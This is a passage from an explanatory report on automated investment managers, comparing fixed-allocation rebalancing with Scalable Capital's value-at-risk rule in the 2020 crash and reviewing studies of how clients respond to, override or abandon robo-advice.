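The subsidiary earned a modest $2.1 million from the fund in the year to October 2019 and had to pay most of the fund's running costs out of that. By comparison, managing $10 billion at 0.25% would have brought in at most $25 million. Greed is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the firm had planned to charge twice the fee.

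Still, a fiduciary that wants to put clients into a product that pays it more needs their informed consent, and two weeks of silence is weak evidence of that. Some clients surely read the notice and liked the idea. Others never opened it, and the fund's inflows don't show how many clients were in each group. Silence is good enough when a firm swaps one index fund for a similar one, but this change added both a new kind of risk and a new payment to the firm, so Wealthfront should have asked clients to opt in. It could have offered the fund to everyone with $100,000 and bought it only for those who said yes, even though the fund would have been smaller.

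Wealthfront used a default again when it closed the fund. Clients in its standard portfolios who did nothing moved to a version without it. Those who had customized their portfolios got three ordinary ETFs in its place, with 60% in US stocks, 20% in US bonds and 20% in emerging-market bonds. This time Wealthfront could much more safely assume that clients who did nothing would accept the change, because it removed the borrowing and the fee to Wealthfront's subsidiary.

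## Two trading rules in the crash of March 2020

The S&P 500 fell 34% between February 19 and March 23, 2020, as Covid-19 spread, then rebounded quickly, ending the quarter down 19.6%, according to Sia Partners' *Stock market*. Most automated portfolio managers entered the crash with fixed percentages of stocks and bonds, so their software would buy stocks as prices fell, as in the $720 rebalancing trade.

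Scalable Capital, a German firm, used a rule that worked the other way. Its software tried to keep each client's forecast losses steady, so it sold stocks when those forecasts rose. Scalable Capital managed whole portfolios this way, while Wealthfront's Risk Parity Fund, which worked similarly, held at most a fifth of a client's account.

### Scalable Capital's risk limit

Scalable Capital's clients chose a limit on losses, and the software decided how much to hold in stocks. The firm offered 23 risk categories, from 3% to 25% (Scalable Capital, 2018). Each percentage is a one-year value at risk. In the 15% category, for example, the portfolio should lose more than 15% in only about one year in 20. The firm proposed a category based on each client's questionnaire, and the client could choose a lower one but not a higher one.

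To check a portfolio, the software simulated the coming year up to 10,000 times, based on recent price movements, and found the loss that only 5% of the simulations exceeded. It moved money into safer assets if that loss was above the client's limit, and into riskier ones if it was well below.

The firm forecast risk rather than returns, which it thought were hopeless to predict. Its white paper supports this with weekly data on the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2015. Whether the index rose or fell in one week was almost no help in predicting its direction the next. The size of the moves was much easier to predict because turbulent weeks tended to follow turbulent weeks. This pattern was still detectable a year later.

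A simplified version of the rule fits on one line. This is an illustration and not the firm's own model, which covered many funds and the links between them:

*share in stocks = loss limit ÷ (1.65 × volatility)*

The formula uses 1.65 because, if returns follow a bell curve, the return is more than 1.65 standard deviations below the average in about one year in 20. It assumes that the average return is zero and that the rest of the money is in something whose value doesn't change. With a limit of 15% and volatility of 18%, the client can hold about 50% in stocks. If volatility rises to 60%, she can hold only about 15%.

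The firm's own forecasts show that the rule could cut stock holdings when prices are near their lowest. The firm put the value at risk of US stocks at 27% in September 2014 and 53% on January 13, 2009, which the white paper describes as shortly before the end of that bear market. Under a 15% limit, the rule would have allowed about 56% in stocks in September 2014 and half that, about 28%, in January 2009.

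### Both designs through a fall and a recovery

Two hypothetical clients each have $10,000, half of it in stocks. One portfolio keeps fixed percentages, and the other follows the simplified 15% risk limit. Stocks fall 30%, volatility jumps from 18% to 60%, and the software trades at the bottom. Stocks then rise 40%, which leaves them 2% below where they started. The table shows each client's total, with the part in stocks in brackets.

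| | Fixed 50% in stocks | 15% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10,000 ($5,000) | $10,000 ($5,000) |
| After stocks fall 30% | $8,500 ($3,500) | $8,500 ($3,500) |
| After the software trades | $8,500 ($4,250) | $8,500 ($1,275) |
| After stocks rise 40% | $10,200 ($5,950) | $9,010 ($1,785) |

The client with fixed percentages ends up 2% ahead, and the client with the risk limit ends up almost 10% behind. Without any trades, both accounts would have ended at $9,900.

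If stocks had fallen another 30% instead of recovering, the fixed percentages would have left $7,225 and the risk limit about $8,120. Nobody could know on March 23 whether stocks would recover or keep falling, and the risk limit has considerable advantages in a long decline like that of 2007–2009.

The timing of a trade matters as much as its direction. If the software sells before the fall starts, the client with the risk limit never has less than $9,550 and finishes with $9,970. If it sells after stocks have fallen 15%, she finishes with about $9,460. The software also buys stocks back as markets calm down, but at higher prices. If it trades at the bottom, then raises her share in stocks to 30% when stocks have risen 20% and volatility has dropped to 30%, she finishes with about $9,200.

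*The Risk of Risk Limits*, from the index company MSCI, tested rules of this kind on the 2020 crash and found the same pattern. Portfolios with very strict limits did relatively well because they cut stocks at the start, and those with very loose limits did well because they never cut. Portfolios with limits in between did worst because they sold late and missed much of the rebound. By July 28, every portfolio with a limit tight enough to force selling had trailed the stock market.

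A volatility forecast can hardly rise much before prices start to swing, so it always lags somewhat. Scalable Capital deliberately added more delay. According to its white paper, the software didn't react to every daily change because markets usually absorb brief scares quickly, and trading on each one would be wasteful. This makes sense most of the time, but the 2020 fall took less than five weeks, and a rule that waits to see whether higher risk will last can easily miss most of a fall that short.

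### What Scalable Capital's clients got

The fullest record is Scalable Capital's own *Dynamisches Risikomanagement (VaR)* (2024), which gives the median result in each category, after costs and before tax. The 15% category lost 12.8% in the year to March 31, 2020. It gained 15.0% in the next year, which began about a week after the market's low. Over the two years together, it gained 0.3%.

Over two years, the riskier 20% category gained 0.1%, losing 15.8% and then gaining 18.9%, while the 10% category gained 3.9%.

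The only figure for Scalable Capital's loss at the worst point of the crash is an outside estimate. Evergreen's *Aktive Risikomanagement-Ansätze digitaler Vermögensverwalter im Vergleich* (2023) compares Scalable Capital with Whitebox, another German service, and with Evergreen's own fund. Evergreen is a competitor and its own fund comes out best, so the comparison calls for some caution. The paper took its figure for Scalable Capital's worst fall from a broker-comparison site that had invested real money in the service.

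| | Largest fall in 2020 | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| World stocks (in euros) | 34% | +7.0% |
| Scalable Capital, 20% category | 30% (estimate) | −0.4% |
| Whitebox, highest risk level | 28% (estimate) | +0.3% |
| Evergreen, higher-risk fund | 13% | +6.4% |

If these estimates are right, the risk limit spared clients in the 20% category about four percentage points of a 34% fall and then cost them more than seven points of return by the end of the year.

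The real cost was probably higher. Alby (2021), a blogger who had opened accounts in two of the firm's categories, reported 2020 losses of 10.45% in the 20% category and 3.55% in the 10% category. His figure for the 20% category fits the firm's own table much better than Evergreen's −0.4% does. The table shows a gain of 0.1% over the two years from April 2019 through March 2021. Stocks did well in the last nine months of 2019 and the first quarter of 2021, so the portfolio must have done poorly in 2020. A portfolio that fell 30% and finished the year 10% down had recovered at most two thirds of its loss, while world stocks had recovered all of theirs. One would expect this result from software that sold late and then held few stocks during the rebound.

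Alby also had money with a human adviser, at a similar fee, and that portfolio gained 4.3% in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the adviser's portfolio was riskier. It had moved about a third more than the 20% category in both 2018 and 2019, down in one year and up in the other. Even so, it did much better through the crash. Alby closed his 20% account, partly because of a data breach at the firm in October 2020, and kept the 10% one.

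Scalable Capital's standard answer to such comparisons was that clients should judge returns against the risk taken. In a reply to Alby (2017), the firm noted that the 10% category had held only 23% in stocks on average, with 69% in bonds. That is a fair defense of a modest return in a quiet year, but a much weaker defense of the 2020 results, when clients in the 20% category apparently bore most of the market's fall and missed a good part of its recovery.

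The white paper's other argument is that limiting losses calms clients and helps them stay invested through a crisis. This is probably the best argument for the design, since a client who panics and sells everything can do worse than any of the examples above. But a fall of 30% is not much less alarming than a fall of 34%.

After March 2021 the strategy did about as well as ordinary mixed portfolios. Over the next three years the 15% category returned 1.9%, against 1.4% for a BlackRock benchmark with moderate risk. The 20% category returned 6.4%, against 8.4% for the growth benchmark.

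More surprisingly, all seven of the cautious categories, from 3% to 9%, lost more than their limits in the year to March 2023, when bonds and stocks fell together. The 3% category lost 7.6%, after losing 4.1% the year before. The rule protects clients by moving them into safer assets, but those assets caused much of the losses that year.

### What the fixed-percentage services did

In theory, the other services should have been buying stocks as prices fell, but early on they mostly weren't. Goldstone, a researcher tracking American services, told InvestmentNews (*How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off*) that he had seen "minimal rebalancing trades" after the first bad week. He thought managers might be waiting for the volatility to die down.

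Software that did nothing in the first week of the crash may simply have been working as designed. Suppose a service trades only when the share in stocks has drifted five percentage points from its target. A client with a 60% target reaches 55% only after stocks have fallen 18.5%, if her bonds hold their value. That is more than half of the total fall in the 2020 crash.

At least one service, the American firm Axos Invest, sold bonds and bought stocks as the market fell. Sia Partners credits those trades with limiting its losses. That is plausible only for purchases made near the bottom, because stocks bought in the first days of the fall were still below their purchase price at the end of March.

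Over a single quarter, the services' holdings seem to have mattered more than how they traded. Wealthsimple did well partly because about two thirds of its bonds were long-dated US government bonds. Wells Fargo did badly because it held high-yield and emerging-market bonds, which investors dumped along with stocks. Rebalancing also helps a client less when bonds fall with stocks, because it relies on selling assets that have held their value.

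### Why each rule could surprise its client

Both designs followed their mandates, but the mandates held different things constant. Under fixed percentages, the share in stocks stays the same and the risk varies. By the simplified formula, a client with 50% in stocks has a one-in-20 chance of losing at least about 15% when volatility is 18%, and at least about 50% when volatility is 60%. Her risk more than tripled in March 2020, and the software sold some of her bonds to buy stocks. That would have looked like a mistake to her if she remembered the questionnaire as being about how much she could stand to lose.

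A risk limit keeps a portfolio's forecast risk constant by varying the share held in stocks. The obvious surprise for a Scalable Capital client was that the software had sold her stocks after they had fallen, which is what people tell nervous investors not to do.

She could also mistake the 20% limit on her account for a guaranteed maximum loss. It was a forecast for a whole year, and the firm expected to miss it about once in 20 years. Every category stayed within its limit over the year to March 2020, but that calculation includes the gains of 2019. A client who joined in February 2020 and was down by about 30% a month later had missed those gains.

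The firm's messages may have raised expectations. After the Brexit vote in 2016, it told clients by email that its risk management had moved them into more conservative investments in the preceding months, "significantly mitigating the impact of today's price slumps". Alby noticed that the firm didn't say which signals had prompted the move. A client could easily have concluded that the software would also move her out of riskier investments before the next slump.

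However, the rule can respond to turbulence only after it begins. Markets had been turbulent in early 2016 but were calm before February 2020, and this kind of rule holds more stocks when markets are calm. At 12% volatility, the simplified formula allows 76% in stocks under a 15% limit and 100% under a 20% limit. This may be why the 20% category fell almost as far as the market.

The two designs also differ in how easily a client can check them. A client whose portfolio has fixed target percentages can work out from market prices roughly what the software should do, and complain if it does something else. A Scalable Capital client would have needed the firm's simulations to make the same check.

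She also had less control. Without the firm's agreement, she could only lower her category, which would have meant selling still more stocks. If she already had the highest limit the firm would allow her and wanted to stay invested, she had to take her money elsewhere.

Scalable Capital has since moved toward the fixed design. Its *Wertentwicklung Weltportfolio ESG 2026-Q1* (2026) lists numbered portfolios with results from June 30, 2020, three months after the crash. Its *Two new investment strategies with Scalable Wealth* describes newer portfolios that, like the others in the range, return to their initial weights when they drift. The value-at-risk categories were still on sale in March 2024 but appear to have been dropped from the strategy list that Scalable Capital (2025) published in mid-2025.

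## What clients did when markets fell

Depending on the service, a client who disliked what her automated manager did in March 2020 could lower her risk score, withdraw money, stop her deposits, call a person at the firm, or close her account. Boulu-Reshef and Jones, in *Good old lockdown*, studied the leading French service, which allowed a client only to deposit, withdraw or change her risk profile. Wealthfront's client agreement lets a client set her own allocation, which changes the target that the software trades toward. Where a service leaves each decision to the client, she can also override it by ignoring a proposed trade.

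These acts have very different effects. Suppose a client has $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, stocks fall 34%, and bonds don't move. Her account is now worth $7,960. The table shows its value if stocks then return to their old price or fall another 30%.

| What she does after the fall | Stocks recover fully | Stocks fall another 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the software rebalances to 60% stocks | $10,420 | $6,527 |
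| Lowers her risk score, which puts her in 30% stocks | $9,190 | $7,244 |
| Sells everything and holds cash | $7,960 | $7,960 |

Stopping her deposits wouldn't change any of these numbers, because it affects only money she hasn't invested yet. A phone call wouldn't change them either, unless the person who answers talks her into or out of something.

### How often clients used them

The most detailed account data come from the French service. Boulu-Reshef and Jones followed 15,191 clients who had joined by June 2020. They separated automatic monthly deposits from one-off deposits, which clients decide on each time. The table covers the whole service, including new clients.

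| Month | One-off deposits | Scheduled deposits | Withdrawals | Money withdrawn per €100 deposited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 859 | 3,436 | 73 | €37 |
| February 2020 | 2,529 | 4,498 | 74 | €9 |
| March 2020 | 3,785 | 4,721 | 141 | €23 |
| April 2020 | 2,963 | 4,927 | 66 | €9 |

Withdrawals, which include account closures, almost doubled in March 2020 and then immediately fell back. At least 9,900 people had joined by then, so no more than about 1.4% of clients took money out that month. The average withdrawal was about €17,800, more than twice the average opening deposit, so the people who withdrew probably had larger accounts than most. Relative to deposits, withdrawals were higher in December 2018 than in March 2020, as US stocks reached their low after falling almost 20%.

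One-off deposits rose by half in March 2020. Some of these came from new clients, but existing clients were also more likely than usual to add money during the crash. Boulu-Reshef and Jones see this as some evidence of market timing. Lockdown may also have contributed, since people had fewer places to spend money and the French government was supporting their incomes.

The paper also concludes that clients reduced their planned saving, which would make stopping deposits a common override, but that conclusion is shaky. The crash and the lockdown each had a negative estimated effect on scheduled deposits, but in the three weeks when they overlapped, the model adds a positive effect larger than the two negative effects combined. The number of scheduled deposits across the service also rose every month from January 2020 to October 2021. New clients account for part of that growth, but it doesn't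 suggest widespread cancellations.

The main source on American services is what the firms publish. Wealthfront's *Form S-1* (2025), which the firm filed before listing its shares, states that even when returns are negative it does "not typically see net withdrawals from investing accounts". Many clients could still be withdrawing money if others are depositing at least as much. The filing also dates the strong deposits of 2020 from April, after the market's low on March 23, and gives no figure for March.

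The evidence is thinnest for 2022. The French records stop in October 2021. Wealthfront says only that the bear market reduced its investment assets, without separating falling prices from withdrawals. Its cash accounts grew from $2.4 billion at the end of April 2022 to $10.4 billion at the end of January 2023. Some of that money may have come from clients selling stocks, but interest rates were rising fast and the accounts would have attracted savings from banks anyway.

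Wealthfront also reports that it kept about 95% of its clients in each of the two years to January 2025. It counts clients as lost only if all their accounts have been empty for 45 days, so a client who sold all her investments and moved the money to a Wealthfront cash account would count as retained. Stocks also did well in both years, so the figure is weak evidence of how clients behave in a crash.

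In April 2025, President Trump's announcement of tariffs on most US imports sent stocks down sharply. Wealthfront reported that deposits into its automated investing accounts rose 330% on April 3 from the day before. It did not report the amount deposited or the number of withdrawals or lowered risk scores. *Retail investors are buying the dip* (Adamczyk, 2025) reported that Wealthfront's clients had put more net money into cash than into investments in February and March.

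Wealthfront's investment assets fell from $37.8 billion at the end of January 2025 to $37.1 billion at the end of April, so mass withdrawals are unlikely. In March 2026, falling prices and client flows together reduced those assets by 5%, but Wealthfront (2026) recorded $352 million of net deposits into investment accounts.

So few clients seem to have withdrawn, and some bought more. But people who manage their own money did much the same. On the British platform interactive investor, 61% of trades after the tariff announcement were purchases, about the same share as in the first quarter, according to interactive investor's *How have investors reacted to Trump tariffs and market turmoil?*

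### Software users and self-directed investors in the 2020 crash

Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, used daily records from an online platform in Taiwan, where people could pick funds themselves and also hand some of their money to the platform's software. They matched software users with non-users who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash, and compared the two groups' returns in the four weeks after February 24, 2020.

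Investors lost money with or without the software, but those who used it lost less. The difference was $1,599, or 3.7%, on an average portfolio of $43,208, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024). The newspaper also reports a daily advantage of "nearly 13%", which can't be right. It probably misplaced the decimal point, since an advantage of 0.13% a day, compounded over 28 days, comes to about $1,600.

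Younger and less experienced investors gained the most because they had handed over a larger share of their money.

Matching can't account for traits the platform didn't record, and people who choose software may be calmer or better informed. But in the study, their advantage came only from the money the software managed. If they were simply better investors, the money they managed themselves should have done better too.

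The software lost less than the self-directed investors because it moved into less risky funds during the crash, while they kept the risk of their portfolios about the same. Both traded about as often. Yang recommends such software to amateurs who are likely to panic, although the self-directed investors in his study mostly held on, as firms usually tell clients to do.

This makes the study weak evidence about services that keep fixed allocations, such as Betterment, because the Taiwanese software behaved more like Scalable Capital's. The four weeks also ended almost exactly at the market's low, which makes any strategy that sells look better. According to the Star Tribune, the software's users kept their advantage in the recovery, unlike Scalable Capital's clients. In normal markets, Liu and colleagues found no difference in returns between the two groups.

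### Why paying clients distrust the software or leave

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on software even when it does better than a person. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where little is at stake. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied paying clients instead in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025). An earlier version of their paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service those clients used as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services.

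The data cover about 55,000 clients between 2014 and 2018, with an average age of 64 and an average of $758,000 in the service. Software chose the portfolio and made the trades. A human adviser explained the plan when the client joined and stayed in touch afterwards. Clients with more than $500,000 had their own adviser, according to Rossi's (2023) slides on the same study, *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*.

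A scheduling system assigned each new client to an available adviser, regardless of the adviser's skill. This is close to random assignment, and the clients of different advisers looked very similar before they joined. For each client, the researchers rated her adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so that her own decision couldn't affect the rating. They then split the advisers into a stronger half and a weaker half.

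Clients in both groups had nearly the same portfolios and returns, so any difference in how many left came from something else the advisers did. The table shows the share of clients who left each month.

| | After a month with a gain | After a month with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of stronger advisers | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Clients of weaker advisers | 0.45% | 0.58% |

After three years, 90.6% of the stronger advisers' clients were still enrolled, against 86.8% of the weaker advisers' clients.

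The stronger advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the weaker ones. The whole difference came from meetings the advisers arranged, mostly in good markets. When markets fell, the weaker advisers met with their clients more often than the stronger ones did, but by then it was too late to keep some of those clients. The weaker advisers' clients also spent more time on the firm's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401.

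All clients logged in less when markets were down than when they were up. This is compatible with the surge of visitors that took down Betterment's and Wealthfront's websites in February 2018, because clients can rush to log in on one bad afternoon and still log in less over a bad month.

More than 95% of the clients who left gave a reason. The most common, at 29%, was wanting to manage their own money. Another 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of weaker advisers gave these two reasons more often, while those of stronger advisers more often complained about cost or performance. Clients who left a weaker adviser were also 50% more likely to keep investing with Vanguard on their own, so they seem to have lost faith in the service rather than the company.

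The 2023 version of the paper divides algorithm aversion into an ongoing discomfort with the software, pessimism about its returns, and uncertainty about them. The 2025 version estimates how much the advisers affected discomfort and uncertainty. It assumes that a client starts with a reasonable estimate of how much better the service will do than her alternative, and revises it after each month:

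*new estimate = old estimate + (actual result − old estimate) ÷ (n + 1)*

Here *n* is her confidence, expressed as an equivalent number of months of past results. The researchers estimate *n* at about 235 months (roughly 20 years) for clients of stronger advisers and about 142 months (roughly 12 years) for clients of weaker ones. She starts out expecting an advantage of 0.21 percentage points a month. If the service does 5 points worse than she expected in one month, her estimate falls by 0.021 points, or a tenth, with a stronger adviser and by 0.035 points, or a sixth, with a weaker one.

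Greig and colleagues estimate that a stronger adviser helps less by raising clients' confidence than by making them happier to stay enrolled regardless of returns, which accounts for about 90% of the benefit. They value this effect at 0.3% of the portfolio a year, about the same as the service's fee. But this part of the estimate is a residual that includes anything keeping clients enrolled other than returns and confidence, which could be reassurance, trust, or help with taxes.

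New clients seem to be the most easily frightened by falling markets. In Rossi's slides, newer clients of weaker advisers left at a rate of 0.52% a month after the market fell, against 0.30% otherwise. For long-standing clients the rates were 0.46% and 0.42%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is still unclear whether stronger advisers helped new or long-standing clients more in bad months, because the 2025 paper is inconsistent on this point.

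Every client in the study had access to a human adviser, so it compares better advisers with worse ones and doesn't show what clients do without one. It also covers 2014 to 2018, which were mostly good years for stocks, and a month with a loss in that period was not comparable to March 2020.

### Does automation keep people invested?

Wealthfront goes furthest, arguing in its filing that because its clients have chosen a passive strategy, "adverse market performance does not result in client attrition". This does not hold as a general rule, since the weaker advisers in the Vanguard data lost more clients after losses. But few clients left even then, and very few French clients withdrew in the worst month of 2020. It seems clear that most clients of automated managers leave their portfolios alone when markets fall.

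It is much less clear that automation kept clients calm. Wealthfront itself argues that its clients chose a passive strategy, which suggests they may have been patient to begin with. They also have time to wait and money coming in, with an average age of 38 and an average reported income of about $165,000 a year. The French clients opened their accounts with €5,000 to €8,000 on average, out of financial savings of €160,000 to €198,000. If an account holds 4% of a person's savings, a 20% loss on it reduces those savings by only 0.8%, and a person can stay calm about that without help from software.

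Clients who leave also tend to drop out of the evidence. DALBAR, which evaluates financial firms, surveyed 500 clients of automated managers and 500 clients of human advisers about the year 2020. According to Financial Advisor, 55% of the automated managers' clients said their confidence in their adviser had risen significantly, compared with 28% of the human advisers' clients, and 92% said they were likely to stay, compared with 82%.

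The survey recorded these attitudes but didn't check them against account records. Clients who sold in March 2020 and closed their accounts probably weren't included. Nine in ten of the automated managers' clients also credited their adviser with growing their balance, in a year when markets ended higher for almost everyone. Only 28% of them said their adviser had contacted them during the crisis, compared with 48% of clients with human advisers. Clients who mainly want performance may not mind the lack of contact, at least in a year when performance recovers quickly.

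Firms also choose which numbers to publish, so they can publicize a 330% jump in one day's deposits without disclosing how many clients lowered their risk scores that day. Wealthfront did publish one less flattering finding, that over 75% of clients it surveyed in February and March 2025 thought a market crash was at least somewhat probable within six months. If those clients mostly stayed invested, that is mild evidence that they weren't acting on their fears, though it doesn't show whether the reason was software, habit or a good salary.

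Self-directed investors in Taiwan kept their risk steady when markets fell, and those in Britain bought more than they sold. This is the biggest problem for the claim that automation prevents panic selling, because if it did, people without it should panic more. Most investors of any kind do nothing in a crash, so automation has little selling to prevent. It could still make a real difference to the minority who would otherwise sell everything. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to automated or ordinary accounts and following everyone through a crash, including those who left.

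### Mistake or correction?

Firms tend to treat any override in a falling market as a mistake, and sometimes it is. *New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) describes a study of automated tools for peer-to-peer lending, where people lend to each other through a website. Users changed their minds about the software too quickly to see a return from it.

But two clients might both lower their risk scores on March 23, 2020, moving from 60% stocks to 30%, for different reasons. The first has a secure job, won't need the money for 30 years, and has been watching the news. The second works for an airline and may have no salary in April, a risk her questionnaire didn't cover. As in the example above, each ends up with $1,230 less if stocks recover fully. The first client made a mistake, but the second was right to correct a score that no longer fit her situation, even though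 it cost her money.

A third client is harder to judge. Nothing in her life has changed, but she has found out that she can't stand the losses. The French questionnaire asks what a client would do if her investment lost 10% in three months, with answers ranging from investing more to selling everything. She may have honestly answered that she would wait, but she couldn't have known from that question how she would react when a portfolio with 60% in stocks lost about 20% in less than five weeks.

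Her risk score was too high, and she found out only after prices had fallen. The usual advice is to wait for prices to recover before changing the score, but nobody knows when that will be, and she may sell everything in the meantime. In the example, selling everything costs her $2,460 if stocks recover, twice as much as lowering her score. Lowering the score is probably worthwhile if it keeps her from selling everything.

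The reasons Vanguard's clients gave for leaving don't sound much like panic either. Wanting to manage one's own money, or disagreeing with how the software invests, can be sensible. It is uncertain whether leaving cost them money. The service's clients earned about 0.21 percentage points a month more than self-directed investors, but some of the latter held only cash while stocks were rising.

A client's later behavior is a better guide to why she lowered her risk score than the date she lowered it. If she lowers it in a crash and raises it again once prices have recovered, she was probably reacting to prices, and has sold low and bought high. If she leaves it lower for years, the original score was probably too high. Firms could use their own records of these changes to find out which of their questions led to portfolios that were too risky for their clients.

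## A French savings plan where software proposes and people decide

In August 2017 the French asset manager Amundi added a robo-adviser to the employee savings plans it runs. The software proposed a portfolio and, whenever a saver's holdings later drifted too far from it, proposed trades to correct the drift. Each proposal took effect only if the saver approved it.

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied what savers did with these proposals. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data, but cascad, an outside agency, verified that the results can be reproduced.

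### How the service works

Each year, employees in these plans receive part of their pay to spread across funds that their employer selects. The money is locked in for five years or until retirement, though they can move it between funds for free. Before 2017, they chose funds without any advice.

The robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire and builds a portfolio from the same funds the employee could already buy. The website shows the proposed portfolio next to her current one, and if she accepts, the software makes the trades. She can change everything again the next day. For an average saver, the fee comes to about €257 over 17 years.

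After that, the software emails her when her portfolio's overall risk or its share in one type of fund moves too far from the target. Amundi keeps the exact thresholds confidential. Savers got about one alert a year on average. The email suggests that she log in, and the website then offers to rebalance. If she ignores the email, her portfolio keeps drifting.

By November 2018 the service was open to 646,884 employees at about 8,000 companies. About 190,000 started to sign up, but only 14,635 finished, roughly 2% of those with access. Bianchi and Brière followed the subscribers from January 2016 to June 2021 and compared them mainly with a random sample of people who had started to sign up and then declined. The decliners had shown interest, so they are a better comparison than employees who ignored the offer. But the subscribers may have been about to change how they invested anyway.

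| | Sample average | Change after subscribing |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per month | 1.0 | +0.28 |
| Changes of allocation per month | 0.05 | +0.09 |
| Share in stocks | 22% | +3 points |
| Return per year, after fund fees | 3% | +2.6 points |

Excluding the month in which people subscribed halves the rise in logins, to fewer than two extra a year. The login data stop in November 2018, so they can't show whether the interest lasted.

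The gain in returns looks too large, since Bianchi and Brière estimate that the extra 3 percentage points in stocks account for only about 0.3 points of it. They attribute nearly half of the gain to better rebalancing, because subscribers still earned 1.2 points a year more than people who declined but whose portfolios had been close to the software's proposal from the start.

Gaining 1.2 points a year would take a lot of rebalancing. Suppose a saver has €10,000 with 22% in stocks, and stocks fall 30%. Rebalancing at the bottom means buying €515 of stocks, which gains €221 if prices recover fully. That one perfectly timed trade earns 2.2% of her account, so she would need a similar crash and recovery about every two years. The decliners may have made the gap bigger by trading badly, since those who rebalanced tended to move further from their targets. When Bianchi and Brière assume that expected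 returns stay constant over time, the total gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 point a year, which is easier to believe.

In their later paper on the service, *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) find that younger, male and poorer savers gained the most.

### What savers did after an alert

The evidence on alerts is more convincing, because Bianchi and Brière knew the rule that triggered them. They could work out when each decliner would have received an alert by treating the portfolio she had chosen to keep as her target. They then compared people who received an alert with decliners whose holdings had drifted in the same way.

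An alert made subscribers about 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance than people in the same position who had declined the service. By the month after the alert, subscribers' share in stocks was about as close to its target as it had been the month before it, while the share of those who had declined was about four points further away.

Even so, subscribers rebalanced after only 44% of alerts. The share was 22.5% in the falling markets of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, when the software was probably proposing that they buy stocks, and 48% at other times. When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time, and this barely changed in falling markets.

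Ignoring the alerts cost subscribers little. Bianchi and Brière calculated that subscribers would have earned 12.85% in total from September 2017 to June 2021 if the software had made every trade as soon as it sent the alert. Subscribers actually earned 12.61%. The paper gives the yearly cost as 0.025% in its introduction and 0.054% in its main analysis. The second figure fits the totals better and comes to about €19 a year on the average account of €34,811.

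Results varied widely around the average. One saver in ten lost at least 0.7% a year by not following the software exactly, and one in a hundred lost at least 4.1%, while one in ten gained at least 1% a year. Such a spread would be expected from missed rebalancing trades, since skipping a purchase of stocks pays off if prices keep falling. The records are monthly, so they would miss the cost of taking a few days to approve a trade.

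### An experiment with an automatic default

None of the French savers had software that traded automatically, so the study can calculate what it would have earned them but can't show how they would have behaved. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, tested this with an online experiment in Britain in 2022.

The experiment had 1,000 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. The CONTROL group invested without help. In SOFT-ROBO, software recommended a portfolio every week, and participants had to put it in place themselves. In HARD-ROBO, the software put the recommended portfolio in place every week unless the participant overrode it.

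About 80% of each group agreed to go on to the investment stage, so the prospect of software trading for them did not affect whether people continued. Of those who agreed, 742 took part. Each had £50 of experimental money to invest over ten weeks, and the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios.

Each week a random draw picked one of three equally likely outcomes. The table shows what £100 in each asset became.

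| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cash) | £90 | £90 | £90 | Week 1 |
| B | £280 | £10 | £10 | Week 1 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 | Week 4 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 | Week 7 |

The researchers made cash lose 10% every week, partly to discourage people from doing nothing. Asset B broke even on average but lost 90% of its value two weeks out of three. Splitting money equally between B and C was much safer, because £100 became £145 in two outcomes out of three.

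A mix of 40% cash, 30% B and 30% C beats Asset D in every outcome, turning £100 into £123, £123 or £42. Many people missed this, including one HARD-ROBO participant who emailed the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and planned to overrule the software.

The software based its portfolios on each participant's earlier choice among five lotteries, which served as a simple risk questionnaire. Participants in all three groups got a weekly reminder to check their portfolios.

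| | CONTROL | SOFT-ROBO | HARD-ROBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B against C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row compares each person's portfolios with the best ones for her risk tolerance, using the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum she would find as good as the gamble she was taking. The best portfolio is by definition the one the software recommended, so HARD-ROBO participants could lose on this measure only by overriding the software. The experiment therefore can't show whether software gives good advice, only how people respond to advice that is good by design. Many SOFT-ROBO participants didn't act on it.

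The result in the first row is less dramatic than it looks. For the most cautious participants, the software kept 98% in cash for the first three weeks and 93% after that, so some people who "stayed invested" had only a few pounds at risk. SOFT-ROBO and CONTROL participants also started with everything in cash, so those who did nothing look as if they had chosen to leave the market. Because the experiment ended after week ten, there is no evidence on whether participants who had moved into cash would have bought risky assets again.

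HARD-ROBO participants visited the site most often, even though the software did the work for them. About two thirds of their visits were to check the portfolio or confirm the software's choice, and the rest were to override it. They also moved further from the software's portfolio after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money. Still, 44% didn't visit at all in the last week, and the software rebalanced their portfolios anyway.

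### When people ask for advice, and when they disagree with it

If the software gives advice only on request, some people never ask for it. Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, ran two experiments on the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The participants, mostly students, traded six made-up assets without knowing which were more likely to rise. The asset with the highest price was always the best bet, because its past rises were evidence that it was one of the assets more likely to rise.

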